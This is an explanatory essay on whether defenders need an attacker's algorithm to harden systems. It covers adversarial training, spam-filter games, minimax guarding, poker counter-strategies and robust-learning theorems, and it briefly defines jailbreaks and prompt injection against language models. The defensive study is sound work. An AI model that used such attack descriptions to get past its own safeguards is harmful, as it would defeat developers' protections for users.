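# Whether hardening a system requires the attacker's algorithm, and how far defences transfer between attacks

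## What a defender can know about an attacker

Hardening a system means changing it so that attackers defeat it less often. Software companies fix bugs before anyone exploits them, email providers retrain their spam filters, and language model developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests however users phrase them. Defenders in all three fields also attack their own systems for practice, which security people call penetration testing or red teaming.

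That practice has led to a stronger claim, that a defender can harden a system only by testing and training it against the attacking algorithm or something close to it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this claim for AI agents that break into computers. It argues that such agents make tailored attacks cheap enough to aim at thousands of targets. Refusals and filters do not stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and existing defensive tools find flaws but "struggle to predict how attacks will occur". The paper concludes that defenders must build their own offensive agents and keep them in audited test ranges. Whether that follows depends on exactly what a defender lacks without such an agent, and the claim is vague on this point.

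### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that a defender needs to know about the attacker has three forms. The strongest requires the attacker's algorithm itself, meaning the procedure the attacker uses to search for something that defeats the system. The middle form requires only a close analogue, which shares the real attacker's search method, underlying model or typical targets. Zhuo and colleagues hold roughly this view, since they ask defenders to build their own agents rather than obtain the criminals'. The weak form requires only some experience of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language-model defences that rely on the weak form. Their designers train the model on a varied set of known attacks and expect the resistance to carry over to new ones.

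"Strong" and "weak" here describe how much the defender must have. If the three claims are read as promises of success, their order reverses, because "some experience of attacks will do" promises success to the defender who has the least. It therefore matters whether someone is claiming that access to the attacker is necessary, sufficient or helpful. One system hardened without the attacker's algorithm refutes the claim that the algorithm is necessary, and one defender who had it and still failed refutes the claim that it is sufficient. Neither case shows how much the algorithm helps a defender with a limited budget, which has to be measured.

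All three forms also assume that a defender who has a description of what attackers can do, but no actual attacks, will make little progress.

### What the owner of a spam filter might know

An email provider's spam filter, for example, scores each message and blocks those with high scores. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes spammers as writing message templates that score low with current filters and sending them through networks of hijacked computers. The provider might know four different things about the spammers.

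A defender might have a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker may do, what they may see and what resources they may use, whatever their algorithm. An email provider, for example, might assume that spammers can rewrite their own messages but not anyone else's, that they can send test messages to accounts they own to see which arrive, and that they lose sales if they garble an advertisement too much to be read. From these assumptions, without any captured spam, the provider can choose signals that spammers cannot change cheaply, and can sometimes calculate the worst that any spammer could do. There are standard terms for how much an attacker can see. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and all its parameters, from black-box access, where the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may,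 for instance, send a limited number of queries or see the model's scores.

The provider might also have a sample of past attacks from its users' spam folders. It can train a filter on these to catch repeats and near-repeats. But spammers wrote those messages to beat an earlier filter, and the new one gives them a reason to change what they write. Ordinary machine learning assumes that future data will resemble the training data. A provider that watches live spammers and learns afterwards which messages got through can keep adding to its sample, but each addition is a spam message it failed to block.

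Attack access means being able to run an attack on one's own system and see what succeeds, without necessarily knowing how the attack works. For example, the provider might hire a firm that takes a draft filter and returns messages that get past it, without explaining its method. Theorists call such a supplier an attack oracle. The provider can then test every draft before release and train on the messages the firm returns. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) examines whether a learner can do without an explicit description of the changes an attacker may make. It points out that adversarial training, the most common hardening method, already does, since it runs an attack procedure and trains on the results. If the firm finds no messages that get past the filter, though, the provider cannot tell whether the filter is good or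 the firm is bad at finding them.

Last, the provider might know the algorithm's inner workings. Suppose the source code of a spammer's template generator leaks. The provider can read which words the generator swaps, which score it is designed to lower and when it stops, and can predict messages it has not yet produced. But a careless provider could also build a filter that relies on a quirk of this generator and doesn't stop other spammers.

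Someone who thinks a defender "needs the attack" may mean any of the last three, and a defender can have one without the others. The hired firm gives the provider attack access without the inner workings. A provider with source code it cannot run has the inner workings but no attack access.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with the correct responses attached. For the spam filter it goes like this:

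1. Take a batch of messages, each with its correct label, spam or not.
2. Run an attack on each message against the filter as it now stands, looking for a permitted change that makes the filter's error as large as possible.
3. Keep the original label. A disguised advertisement is still spam.
4. Adjust the filter's parameters so that it does better on the altered messages.
5. Go back to the first step with the adjusted filter, and attack that one.

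Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of this procedure into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In words: choose the model whose average loss is smallest when every input arrives in its most damaging permitted form. Part by part:

- $(x,y)$: an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, drawn at random from the data the model will meet.
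- $\delta\in\mathcal{S}$: the attacker may add any change $\delta$ from the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$.
- $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$: the loss, a number that grows as the model with parameters $\theta$ gets the changed input more badly wrong.
- $\max$: the attacker picks the change that hurts most.
- $\mathbb{E}$: average the damage over all inputs.
- $\min$: the defender picks the parameters that keep this average lowest.

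The formula contains $\mathcal{S}$, which belongs to the threat model, and a maximum over everything in $\mathcal{S}$, but not the attacker's algorithm. An algorithm is needed only to find that maximum, and for a simple enough model the maximum can be calculated without a search. Suppose a spam filter multiplies each feature of a message by a weight and adds up the results, and the spammer can shift each feature by at most 0.1. If the absolute values of the weights sum to 12, no spammer can lower any score by more than 1.2, whatever software they use. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) does the same calculation for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, where the worst change has an exact formula.

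No such shortcut exists for neural networks, so the defender searches for the worst permitted change. The fast gradient sign method, from the same 2014 paper, moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step: $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues use, takes many smaller steps and, whenever one leads outside the permitted set, moves back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry and colleagues treat both as attempts to solve the inner maximum, the first crude and the second better. They justify step 4 by Danskin's theorem, which says that, at the worst permitted change, the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked input also lowers the worst-case loss. They add that the theorem's conditions do not hold exactly, because their networks are not smooth, and that their attack finds only approximate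 maxima.

If the defender's own search reliably finds the most damaging change in $\mathcal{S}$, knowing the attacker's algorithm would not help, because no algorithm can find a worse change in $\mathcal{S}$. If the search misses some damaging changes, an attacker who searches differently may find them, so a low training loss does not show that the model is robust. And if $\mathcal{S}$ leaves out something that real attackers do, even a perfect search will miss it. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients can do much better than projected gradient descent, so a model trained against it would resist all such attackers. Four years later, Montasser and colleagues noted that nobody had proved that adversarial training protects even against future attacks by the same algorithm.

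Practice varies most at step 5. Some defenders collect a fixed stock of attacks, train on them once and stop. Others use an in-loop attacker, which reruns the attack against the current model throughout training. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) covers a single round of retraining on attack samples, but describes the ideal as computing new samples for each newly trained network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* renews the attacks during training, taking half of the loss from clean inputs and half from inputs freshly attacked against the current model. Renewal matters because a filter can learn to block every message in an old archive and still be easy to beat with new ones. It requires access to the attack for as long as training lasts and the compute to keep running it, whereas a defender with a fixed stock needs only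 the archive.

Even an attack run inside the training loop targets only the model's current parameters. The 2014 paper points out that training with the fast gradient sign method cannot account for how the attack will change when those parameters change.

### Transfer, and what makes two attackers alike

Transfer is the protection that a defence built against one attack gives against another. Suppose attacks A and B each get 60 of 100 spam messages past a filter. After the provider trains the filter against A, A gets 5 through and B gets 45. The filter now stops 55 more of A's messages and 15 more of B's, so the defence has transferred modestly to B.

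The literature also uses "transfer" to describe an attack developed on one model working on another. An attacker who cannot see inside the target trains a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it, and tries them on the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this among the standard ways of attacking a model from outside. It can succeed even when the two models have different designs or were trained on separate data. This differs from the transfer of a defence, which concerns whether the same defended model withstands different attacks.

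How far a defence transfers presumably depends on how alike the two attacks are, and attackers can be alike in at least four ways.

They may have the same permitted moves. Two spammers who only swap words share them; a third who puts the whole advertisement into a picture does not. The two main attacks on language models differ in just this respect. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these divert the model from its user's task. The jailbreaker writes the request itself and works against the developer. The injector controls one document among many and usually works against the user. (NIST's glossary defines prompt injection more widely, so as to include text that the user types.)

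Different attackers may use the same search method. Nasr and colleagues sort attacks on language models into four families: following the model's gradients, training another model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, mutating prompts and keeping the most effective ones, and having people try attacks themselves.

Attackers that use different methods may exploit the same weakness. For example, a patient human and a program that mutates messages may both discover that a filter trusts any message that appears to continue an earlier conversation.

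Two attackers may have the same strength, meaning computing power, skill and number of attempts. Two spammers can run identical software and get very different results if one has ten test messages and the other has ten million.

Real attackers often resemble the defender's stand-in in some ways but not others. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. The attackers who got past it cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods that researchers favour. A defender who had practised only against gradient attacks would have prepared for the wrong search method and perhaps the wrong permitted moves. The middle form of the claim must therefore specify in which respects the stand-in has to be close to the real attacker. Studies of image classifiers, language models and Go programs test these kinds of similarity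 separately, and a result about one kind does not necessarily hold for the others.

### Who commits first

The attacks discussed so far have mostly been fixed, meaning they were made without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks to AI systems that predict their surroundings, counts any test of a fixed attack on a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and holds that such a test cannot support a claim of robustness against someone who knows the defence.

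The assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second rule was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. Security researchers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and apply it beyond ciphers. For machine learning, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* takes it to mean that the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence. A defender may still keep some small secret if an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The assumption is harsh on defenders, but a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge also survives one with less, and the converse does not hold.

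Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the defender's system, but not that the defender knows anything about the attacker. This is fairly realistic for spam filtering, because the provider has to deploy a filter before it can block anything, and spammers then probe the filter and write their templates to suit. Brückner and Scheffer model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and replies. The provider, as leader, should choose the filter that does least badly against the spammer's best reply. Their spammer wants to deliver mail and avoid the effort of rewriting it, which is not quite the same as wanting to hurt the provider, so a filter built for the worst case can be needlessly pessimistic. To do better, the provider has to know how the spammer weighs that effort against delivering mail. The provider can retrain the filter later,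 but spammers can then probe the new one too, and a developer who has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

Some researchers have modelled the game in reverse, with the spammer disclosing the coming change before the provider chooses a filter. Brückner and Scheffer object that this contradicts the intuition of the problem, and remark that it makes the provider's task simple. The reversed game is close to what a defender would need under the strongest form of the claim. But knowing the attacker's algorithm gives the defender this advantage only if the attacker keeps using it unchanged, or if it includes the rule by which the attacker will respond to the new filter. A human attacker has no such rule to leak. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that algorithms alone rarely produce the best attacks on computer systems, and that people find them with the help of software. A defender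 can more easily obtain an AI agent's way of responding, since the agent is a program the defender can run repeatedly, but the people who direct the real agent can still change its instructions after seeing the defence.

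## What can be proved about defending against an unknown attacker

A defender who knows the rules and stakes of a game can cap its losses without knowing anything about its opponent. Game theorists call the policy with the lowest cap a minimax strategy.

### One guard and two doors

A building has two doors, A and B, and one guard. If an attacker tries door A while the guard is at B, the owner loses 4. If the attacker tries B while the guard is at A, the owner loses 1. An attacker who meets the guard gets nothing.

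Each night the guard picks a door at random, choosing A with probability $q$. The owner's average loss is then $4(1-q)$ from an attack on A and $q$ from an attack on B. Both equal 0.8 when $q=0.8$, so a guard who stands at A 80% of the time limits the average loss to 0.8 a night against any attacker. No other policy has a lower limit, because more time at A raises the loss from an attack on B, and less time raises the loss from an attack on A. The guard can publish the policy as long as each night's choice stays secret, just as a cipher's key must under Kerckhoffs's principle.

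Now suppose the guard learns that the attacker chooses A 90% of the time. The expected loss becomes $0.9\times 4(1-q)+0.1q = 3.6-3.5q$, so the best response to this attacker is to guard A every night, which cuts the expected loss to 0.1. But an attacker who notices can switch to B and cause a loss of 1 every night.

| Time at door A | Loss if the attacker picks A 90% of the time | Loss against the worst attacker |
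|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The guard can work out the 80% policy from the doors and the losses alone, which amount to a threat model. To get below 0.8, the guard needs a model of the attacker, and any policy that uses the model to do so loses more than 0.8 to some other attacker. In this game, the guard can have a guarantee without knowing the attacker's algorithm, but a correct model of the attacker cuts losses eightfold. The guarantee fails if the threat model omits something, such as a window.

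The minimax policy also fails to profit from an attacker's mistakes. An attacker who picks A 90% of the time is playing badly (the strongest attacker would pick B 80% of the time), yet the minimax guard still loses 0.8. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) describes a similar problem in large games such as poker, where programs that approximate minimax play can defeat human experts but tend to win only slightly against weak opponents.

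### Trusting a model part of the way

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes the restricted Nash response, a way to choose a point between the two extremes. The player chooses a model of the opponent and a probability $p$, then solves an altered game. In that game, the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to make the best reply to the player's policy. Setting $p$ to 0 gives the minimax strategy, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model.

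In the two-door game, every 0.01 that the guard adds to the worst-case loss reduces the loss against the modelled attacker by 0.035. Trusting the model is therefore better when $3.5p > 1-p$, or $p > 2/9$. Below that value, the guard's best policy is to watch A 80% of the time, and above it, to watch A all the time. At exactly 2/9, these two policies and all those in between, including the 90% one, do equally well. Poker has far more decisions, so the best policy changes more gradually with $p$. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any $p$ above zero, a restricted Nash response wins at least as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. A strategy's exploitability is how far its result falls below the value of the game against a perfect opponent.

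They tested this on two-player limit Texas hold'em. The full game has about $9\times10^{17}$ states, so they solved a simplified version with 6.45 billion states. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million observed hands each. For each program they computed an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response, choosing $p$ so that the restricted Nash response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 a hand. The table gives winnings in millibets a hand, first against the modelled program and then averaged over the other seven programs in the tournament, including one that approximates minimax play.

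| Program modelled | Best response, against it | Restricted Nash, against it | Near-minimax, against it | Best response, against the others | Restricted Nash, against the others | Near-minimax, against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −167 | 37 | 59 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −63 | 32 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −472 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −318 | 11 | 58 |
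| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | −11 | 52 | 54 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −30 | 50 | 54 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | −2 | 57 | 62 |

Every best response lost money on average to the programs it was not built for. All six best responses to other programs lost even to A60, a failed experiment that a good opponent can beat for over 2,000 millibets a hand. The restricted Nash responses kept much of the gain against the modelled program and still made money from the others. In every row, though, the near-minimax program did better against those others, so even cautious reliance on a model reduced winnings against programs it did not describe.

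Two of the seven programs, S1239 and S1399, were made by the same method from the same simplified game and differed only in how long the computation ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets a hand from S1239, about 30% less than the response built for S1239 won. With restricted Nash responses, the shortfall was only 6 millibets. A defence that stays close to minimax play thus seems to rely on weaknesses that similar opponents share, whereas a full best response also seems to rely on quirks of the program it was built against.

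In a final experiment, a program played against two independently developed competition programs, switching among four counter-strategies during each match according to how well they were doing. Switching among restricted Nash responses won more from these opponents than near-minimax play did, while switching among best responses did poorly. Two opponents is a small sample, but *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) still builds on the same method for large games.

 

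In the method described in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, the free-playing opponent also knows what the player believes about it. The player therefore loses no safety by revealing the model, just as the guard loses none by publishing the 80%.

### The perfect attack oracle

Unlike a poker player, who knows the rules, the owner of a spam filter often cannot list everything that spammers can do to a message. Montasser and colleagues ask what a defender can achieve without such a list if it can run an attack instead.

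In their setting the defender has a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate rules, such as all filters of a certain type, and a random sample of clean, correctly labelled messages. For each message $x$ there is a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$ of versions into which an attacker can turn it, and the defender does not know these sets. The defender wants a rule $h$ with a low robust risk:

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\mathbf{1}[h(z)\neq y]\Big]$$

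This is the share of messages for which at least one permitted version $z$ gets the wrong label. To find such a rule, the defender may query a perfect attack oracle. The defender submits a rule and a labelled message, and the oracle returns a permitted version of the message that the rule gets wrong. If none exists, the oracle certifies that the rule is safe on that message.

The oracle is a black box, like the firm that tests draft filters for the email provider. The defender needs neither the oracle's code nor a description of $\mathcal{U}$, so the same learning procedure works whether spammers swap words or put their text into pictures. A defender who is worried about several kinds of attack can call a separate oracle for each.

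But a perfect oracle does more than an attacker's algorithm, because it can also certify that no permitted change to the message would work as an attack. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets, and that whoever programs one must build $\mathcal{U}$ into it.

Their main theorem is that a defender with a perfect attack oracle can robustly learn a class, whatever $\mathcal{U}$ is, if and only if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension.

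### Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner in a guessing game. In each round, the opponent presents a message, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent announces the correct label. The opponent can announce any label as long as at least one rule in the class fits all the labels announced so far.

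Suppose a filter gives every message a whole-number score from 1 to 1,023, and the class consists of all rules that block messages at or above some cut-off. There are 1,024 such rules, including the one that blocks nothing. The opponent first presents a message that scores 512 and, whether the learner guesses "spam" or "legitimate", announces the opposite, so the learner makes a mistake. If the message is announced as legitimate, the cut-off must be above 512, and if it is announced as spam, the cut-off must be 512 or lower. Either way, 512 rules remain.

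The opponent can force ten mistakes by presenting the middle score each time, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. The learner can limit the mistakes to ten by always giving the answer that most of the remaining rules give, since each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 10. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) works out the exact dimension for threshold rules on any finite number of points.

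If scores can be any real number between 0 and 1, the opponent can keep halving the interval, so the number of mistakes is unbounded. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) uses this example to show how easily a class fails the test, and calls classes that pass it "somewhat contrived".

Yet cut-offs on the real line are among the easiest rules to learn from random examples. How many examples a set of rules needs depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1. They can label one point either way, but they can't label two points in all four ways, because no cut-off blocks the lower score and lets the higher one through.

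The infinity comes partly from assuming unlimited precision. A cut-off stored as a 64-bit number has at most $2^{64}$ values, so a learner that follows the majority makes at most 64 mistakes. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the same argument gives a limit of 16 billion mistakes, which is too large to be useful. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) derives a different bound for networks in which every neuron separates its inputs by a margin of at least $\gamma$. With $k$ layers the bound grows as $1/\gamma^{4k+2}$, so for a three-layer network with a margin of 0.1 it still allows on the order of $10^{14}$ mistakes.

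The opponent also has to control its choices exactly. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) cites proofs that if random noise alters those choices, the VC dimension again determines what a learner can learn.

### How many examples and how many attacks

CycleRobust, the simplest algorithm Montasser and colleagues give, resembles adversarial training with an in-loop attacker. It goes through the training messages and uses the oracle to attack the current rule on each. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm passes the altered message, with its correct label, to a guessing-game learner, which updates the rule. It stops after a full pass in which no attack succeeds.

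It has to stop, because that learner makes at most $\ell$ mistakes, where $\ell$ is the Littlestone dimension. The final rule also depends on only a few of the training messages, those on which an attack succeeded, and yet it is right on all the others under every permitted change. A rule like that is likely to do well on new messages too. To bring the robust risk below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the algorithm needs

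$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\ell+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)\ \text{examples and}\ m\,\ell\ \text{oracle calls.}$$

For the filter with 1,023 scores, achieving a robust risk of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 1,300 examples and 13,000 calls, up to the theorem's unspecified constant factor.

The number of examples a second algorithm needs depends on the VC dimension and a related quantity, the dual VC dimension, but not on $\ell$. However, its number of oracle calls is exponential in those dimensions and still proportional to $\ell$. Both algorithms assume that some rule in the class is right on every permitted version of every message. Without that assumption, a simple method achieves a robust risk within $\varepsilon$ of twice the lowest in the class. Another method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest, but the bound on its oracle calls is exponential in the number of examples.

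No algorithm can avoid dependence on the Littlestone dimension $\ell$ altogether. In the proof, the clean messages are fixed and the learner knows their distribution exactly, but not which of many perturbation sets the attacker has. The learner has to work this out from the oracle's answers, each of which may do little more than halve the possibilities. For cut-off rules this takes a number of calls proportional to $\ell$. For an arbitrary class the proven minimum is only of the order of $\log\log\ell$, which leaves a wide gap. But this minimum still grows without limit as $\ell$ increases, so no finite number of calls suffices when the dimension is infinite. This proves the "only if" half of the theorem.

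### When a description is worth more than an attack

The same three researchers proved in 2019 that a defender who knows $\mathcal{U}$ explicitly can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension. Cut-offs on the real line have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension, so a defender can learn them robustly from a description of what attackers may do, but not from a perfect attack alone.

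Suppose attackers can move any message's score up or down by at most 0.1, and some cut-off still separates spam from other messages despite these changes. A defender who knows that limit can set the cut-off 0.1 below the lowest-scoring spam in its sample. With a reasonable sample, this rule correctly classifies nearly all future messages, however attackers choose their changes, and the defender doesn't need to run any attacks. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, also relies on a description of the permitted changes.

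A defender with only the oracle does not know the 0.1. It submits a cut-off, receives one altered message that gets past, moves the cut-off, and receives another that barely gets past. The theorem has to allow for oracles that always return the least informative example, and the defender would probably learn more from a hired firm that returned its most extreme successes. Even so, the result is evidence that a threat model can be useful without example attacks, and in this setting it is more valuable than the oracle.

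### Attackers that sometimes miss

Real attack programs miss some attacks, so Montasser and colleagues also consider an imperfect oracle, an attacker $\mathbb{A}$ that the defender can run as a black box. The defender runs $\mathbb{A}$ against the current rule on fresh messages, updates the rule whenever an attack succeeds, and releases the first rule that survives a long enough series of attacks. The number of examples and the number of attack runs are both of order $\ell\log(\ell/\delta)/\varepsilon$.

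With 1,023 scores, at most ten updates can occur, so the defender tests at most eleven rules. A rule that fails against more than 1% of attacks has less than one chance in 200 of surviving 540 in a row. A defender who releases the first rule to survive 540 attacks in a row needs at most about 6,000 attacks in total, and can be about 95% confident that the rule will fail against at most 1% of $\mathbb{A}$'s future attacks.

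This guarantee covers only $\mathbb{A}$. A stronger attacker may defeat the released rule almost every time. The proof also requires that $\mathbb{A}$ does not learn or adapt over time. $\mathbb{A}$ receives each rule as an input and may tailor its attack to that rule, but its way of doing so must stay the same before and after release.

### Counting successful attacks

The online version of the model drops that condition. The defender deploys a rule, and an attacker who knows the rule tries to beat it. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered message and its true label and updates the rule. If some rule in the class correctly classifies everything the attacker can produce, the defender can limit the total number of successful attacks to $\ell$. The attacker may change methods at any time, hand over to someone else, or use attacks nobody had thought of when the defender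 deployed the filter.

With 1,023 scores, at most ten attacks can succeed. The defender doesn't need access to the attack beforehand or a description of $\mathcal{U}$. The lower bound shows that some attacker can succeed about five times against any learner, even one that knows the distribution of clean messages.

This is the most direct theoretical answer to the claim that hardening requires knowing the attack in advance. But the defender learns only from attacks that succeed, and each success counts equally in the theorem, however much damage it does. Ten break-ins at a bank may do far more harm than ten spam messages reaching inboxes. An attacker who has found a weakness can also save it for when it will do the most damage.

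### Knowing only a family of possible attacks

Defenders usually know something about $\mathcal{U}$ without knowing it exactly. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies a learner that knows only a family containing the true perturbation set. The easiest families are ordered, meaning that, of any two members, one is at least as demanding as the other. For example, the family is ordered when attackers can shift the score by up to some unknown amount.

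For an ordered family, a finite VC dimension is enough and the defender needs no attack, provided again that some rule in the class withstands the true attacker. The defender finds the strongest attacker in the family that some rule can withstand on the whole training sample, and adopts that rule. With cut-offs, this means placing the cut-off halfway between the highest-scoring legitimate message and the lowest-scoring spam. On the training sample, it then withstands the largest shift that any cut-off can, and so also the true shift, whatever its size.

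If no rule is perfect, that reasoning no longer holds, because preparing for a larger shift can mean giving up accuracy against a smaller one. Lechner and colleagues show that learning from examples alone can then fail even for an ordered family and a class of VC dimension 1. A perfect attack oracle makes learning possible again, because the defender can use it to find, by binary search, how demanding the true perturbation set is. An oracle also suffices when the family is a union of several ordered ones and some rule is perfect, for instance when the defender knows neither the size of the permitted changes nor which of four ways of measuring size applies. Without an oracle, learning can fail even when the union contains only two ordered families.

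For some families, even the oracle is not enough. Suppose legitimate mail always scores −3 and spam always scores 3. Attackers can raise legitimate scores by up to $a$ and lower spam scores by up to $b$, and the two resulting ranges almost meet. The only safe cut-offs lie in the narrow gap between them, which could be anywhere from −3 to 3, and no finite number of oracle answers is guaranteed to locate it.

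*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) extends the idea of a family to a version of the online game in which the opponent also chooses the clean messages and reveals each one after the guess. The learner keeps one expert for each candidate perturbation set, follows the majority, dismisses experts that err, and recalls them all when none are left. If there are $N$ candidates and the expert for the true set makes at most $D$ mistakes, the learner makes at most $(D+1)\log_2 N$ mistakes. With 1,024 candidates and $D=10$, the bound is 110 mistakes. A thousand times as many candidates only about doubles it, so a defender can use a long list, as long as it includes the true set.

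### Declining to answer

A filter that can quarantine doubtful messages can do better. In the example with scores of −3 and 3, it can deliver messages that score −3, block those that score 3 and quarantine everything in between. It is then never wrong about an altered message, and its owner doesn't need to know the attack or the values of $a$ and $b$. Lechner and colleagues count abstaining as an error only when the message is unaltered. Under this definition, some classes are learnable against every possible perturbation set, by a learner that answers only where all the rules that fit the training data agree.

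In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop perturbation sets and let attackers submit any input, even one unlike anything in the training data. One of their motivating examples is a detector of explicit images, which spammers evade with conspicuous changes such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs that it has to classify:

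1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Refuse to classify the inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs that remain.

The argument for why this works is short. The correct labelling is itself a member of the class, by assumption, and it fits the training examples. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs and had not refused them, the correct labelling would be a classifier of the kind that step 2 looks for, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so it is unlikely to refuse many ordinary inputs. With $n$ training examples, $n$ new inputs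 and a class of VC dimension $d$, the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary inputs refused are both, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For cut-offs on the real line, where $d=1$, 10,000 examples and 10,000 new inputs give about 5.4% at 95% confidence. The attacker may know the algorithm, the training data and $h$, and may have unlimited computing power. So a defender who may abstain and can see the inputs in bulk needs no attack to handle the class that a perfect attack oracle could not make learnable.

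The batch is essential because an attacker who finds a single error can submit it thousands of times, and a classifier that considers each input separately will accept every copy. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one image that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. SelectiveNet, an existing method that abstains without looking at the batch, had an error rate of 77% on a test set in which half the images were such copies. A simple variant of their own method, which learns to tell new inputs from training inputs, made few errors and refused few ordinary letters.

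Rejectron can refuse any number of the attacker's own inputs. That suits a spam filter, but it lets an attacker succeed if their aim is to keep the system from answering. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) therefore counts each refusal as a fraction $\alpha$ of an error. If attackers corrupt a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, the average loss is at most $\gamma\alpha$ plus the ordinary learning error. For example, if attackers corrupt 20% of the inputs and a refusal counts as a tenth of an error, they add at most 0.02 to the average loss.

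### Conditions that real systems do not meet

Most of these guarantees require a rule in the class that is right on everything the attacker can produce, and nobody has found such a rule for photographs or for requests to a language model. A rule that is only nearly perfect can give a much weaker guarantee. In the abstention setting, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if we know only that some classifier errs on at most a share $\eta$ of inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and false refusals will both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is about 3.5% when $\eta=1\%$.

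The proofs mostly count examples and oracle calls and leave out computing time. The learner that achieves the bound of $\ell$ successful attacks must compare the Littlestone dimensions of enormous sets of rules before each guess. Lechner and colleagues assume procedures that find the best rule for a given sample, and note that these are often computationally hard. Montasser and colleagues call their methods "perhaps not easily implementable" at this stage. Developers instead train neural networks by gradient descent, for which the theorems give no guarantee.

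The online results also require the defender to notice every successful attack and learn the correct label. But a spam filter's owner hears only about the messages that users report, and a skilled intruder may go undetected. Ashkezari lists learning from partial feedback as an open problem, along with learning online from an attack oracle when the defender knows nothing about the perturbation set.

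Researchers have proved the least about transfer between attacks. Montasser and colleagues prove one guarantee that covers every attacker with the same permitted moves but requires a perfect oracle. Their other guarantee requires only an ordinary attack program, but it covers only that program. They leave open when a model trained against one attacker will withstand a different one. Dai and colleagues have since proved a bound for attacks that the defender did not foresee, but most of what researchers know about transfer comes from experiments.

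## Defences that hold for every attack within stated limits

Engineers have built image classifiers, language-model agents and ciphers with the same kind of guarantee as the guard who watches door A 80% of the time. Each guarantee covers every attacker within a stated threat model, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet, and none depends on training against an attack. These systems are the best evidence against the claim that hardening requires the attacker's algorithm.

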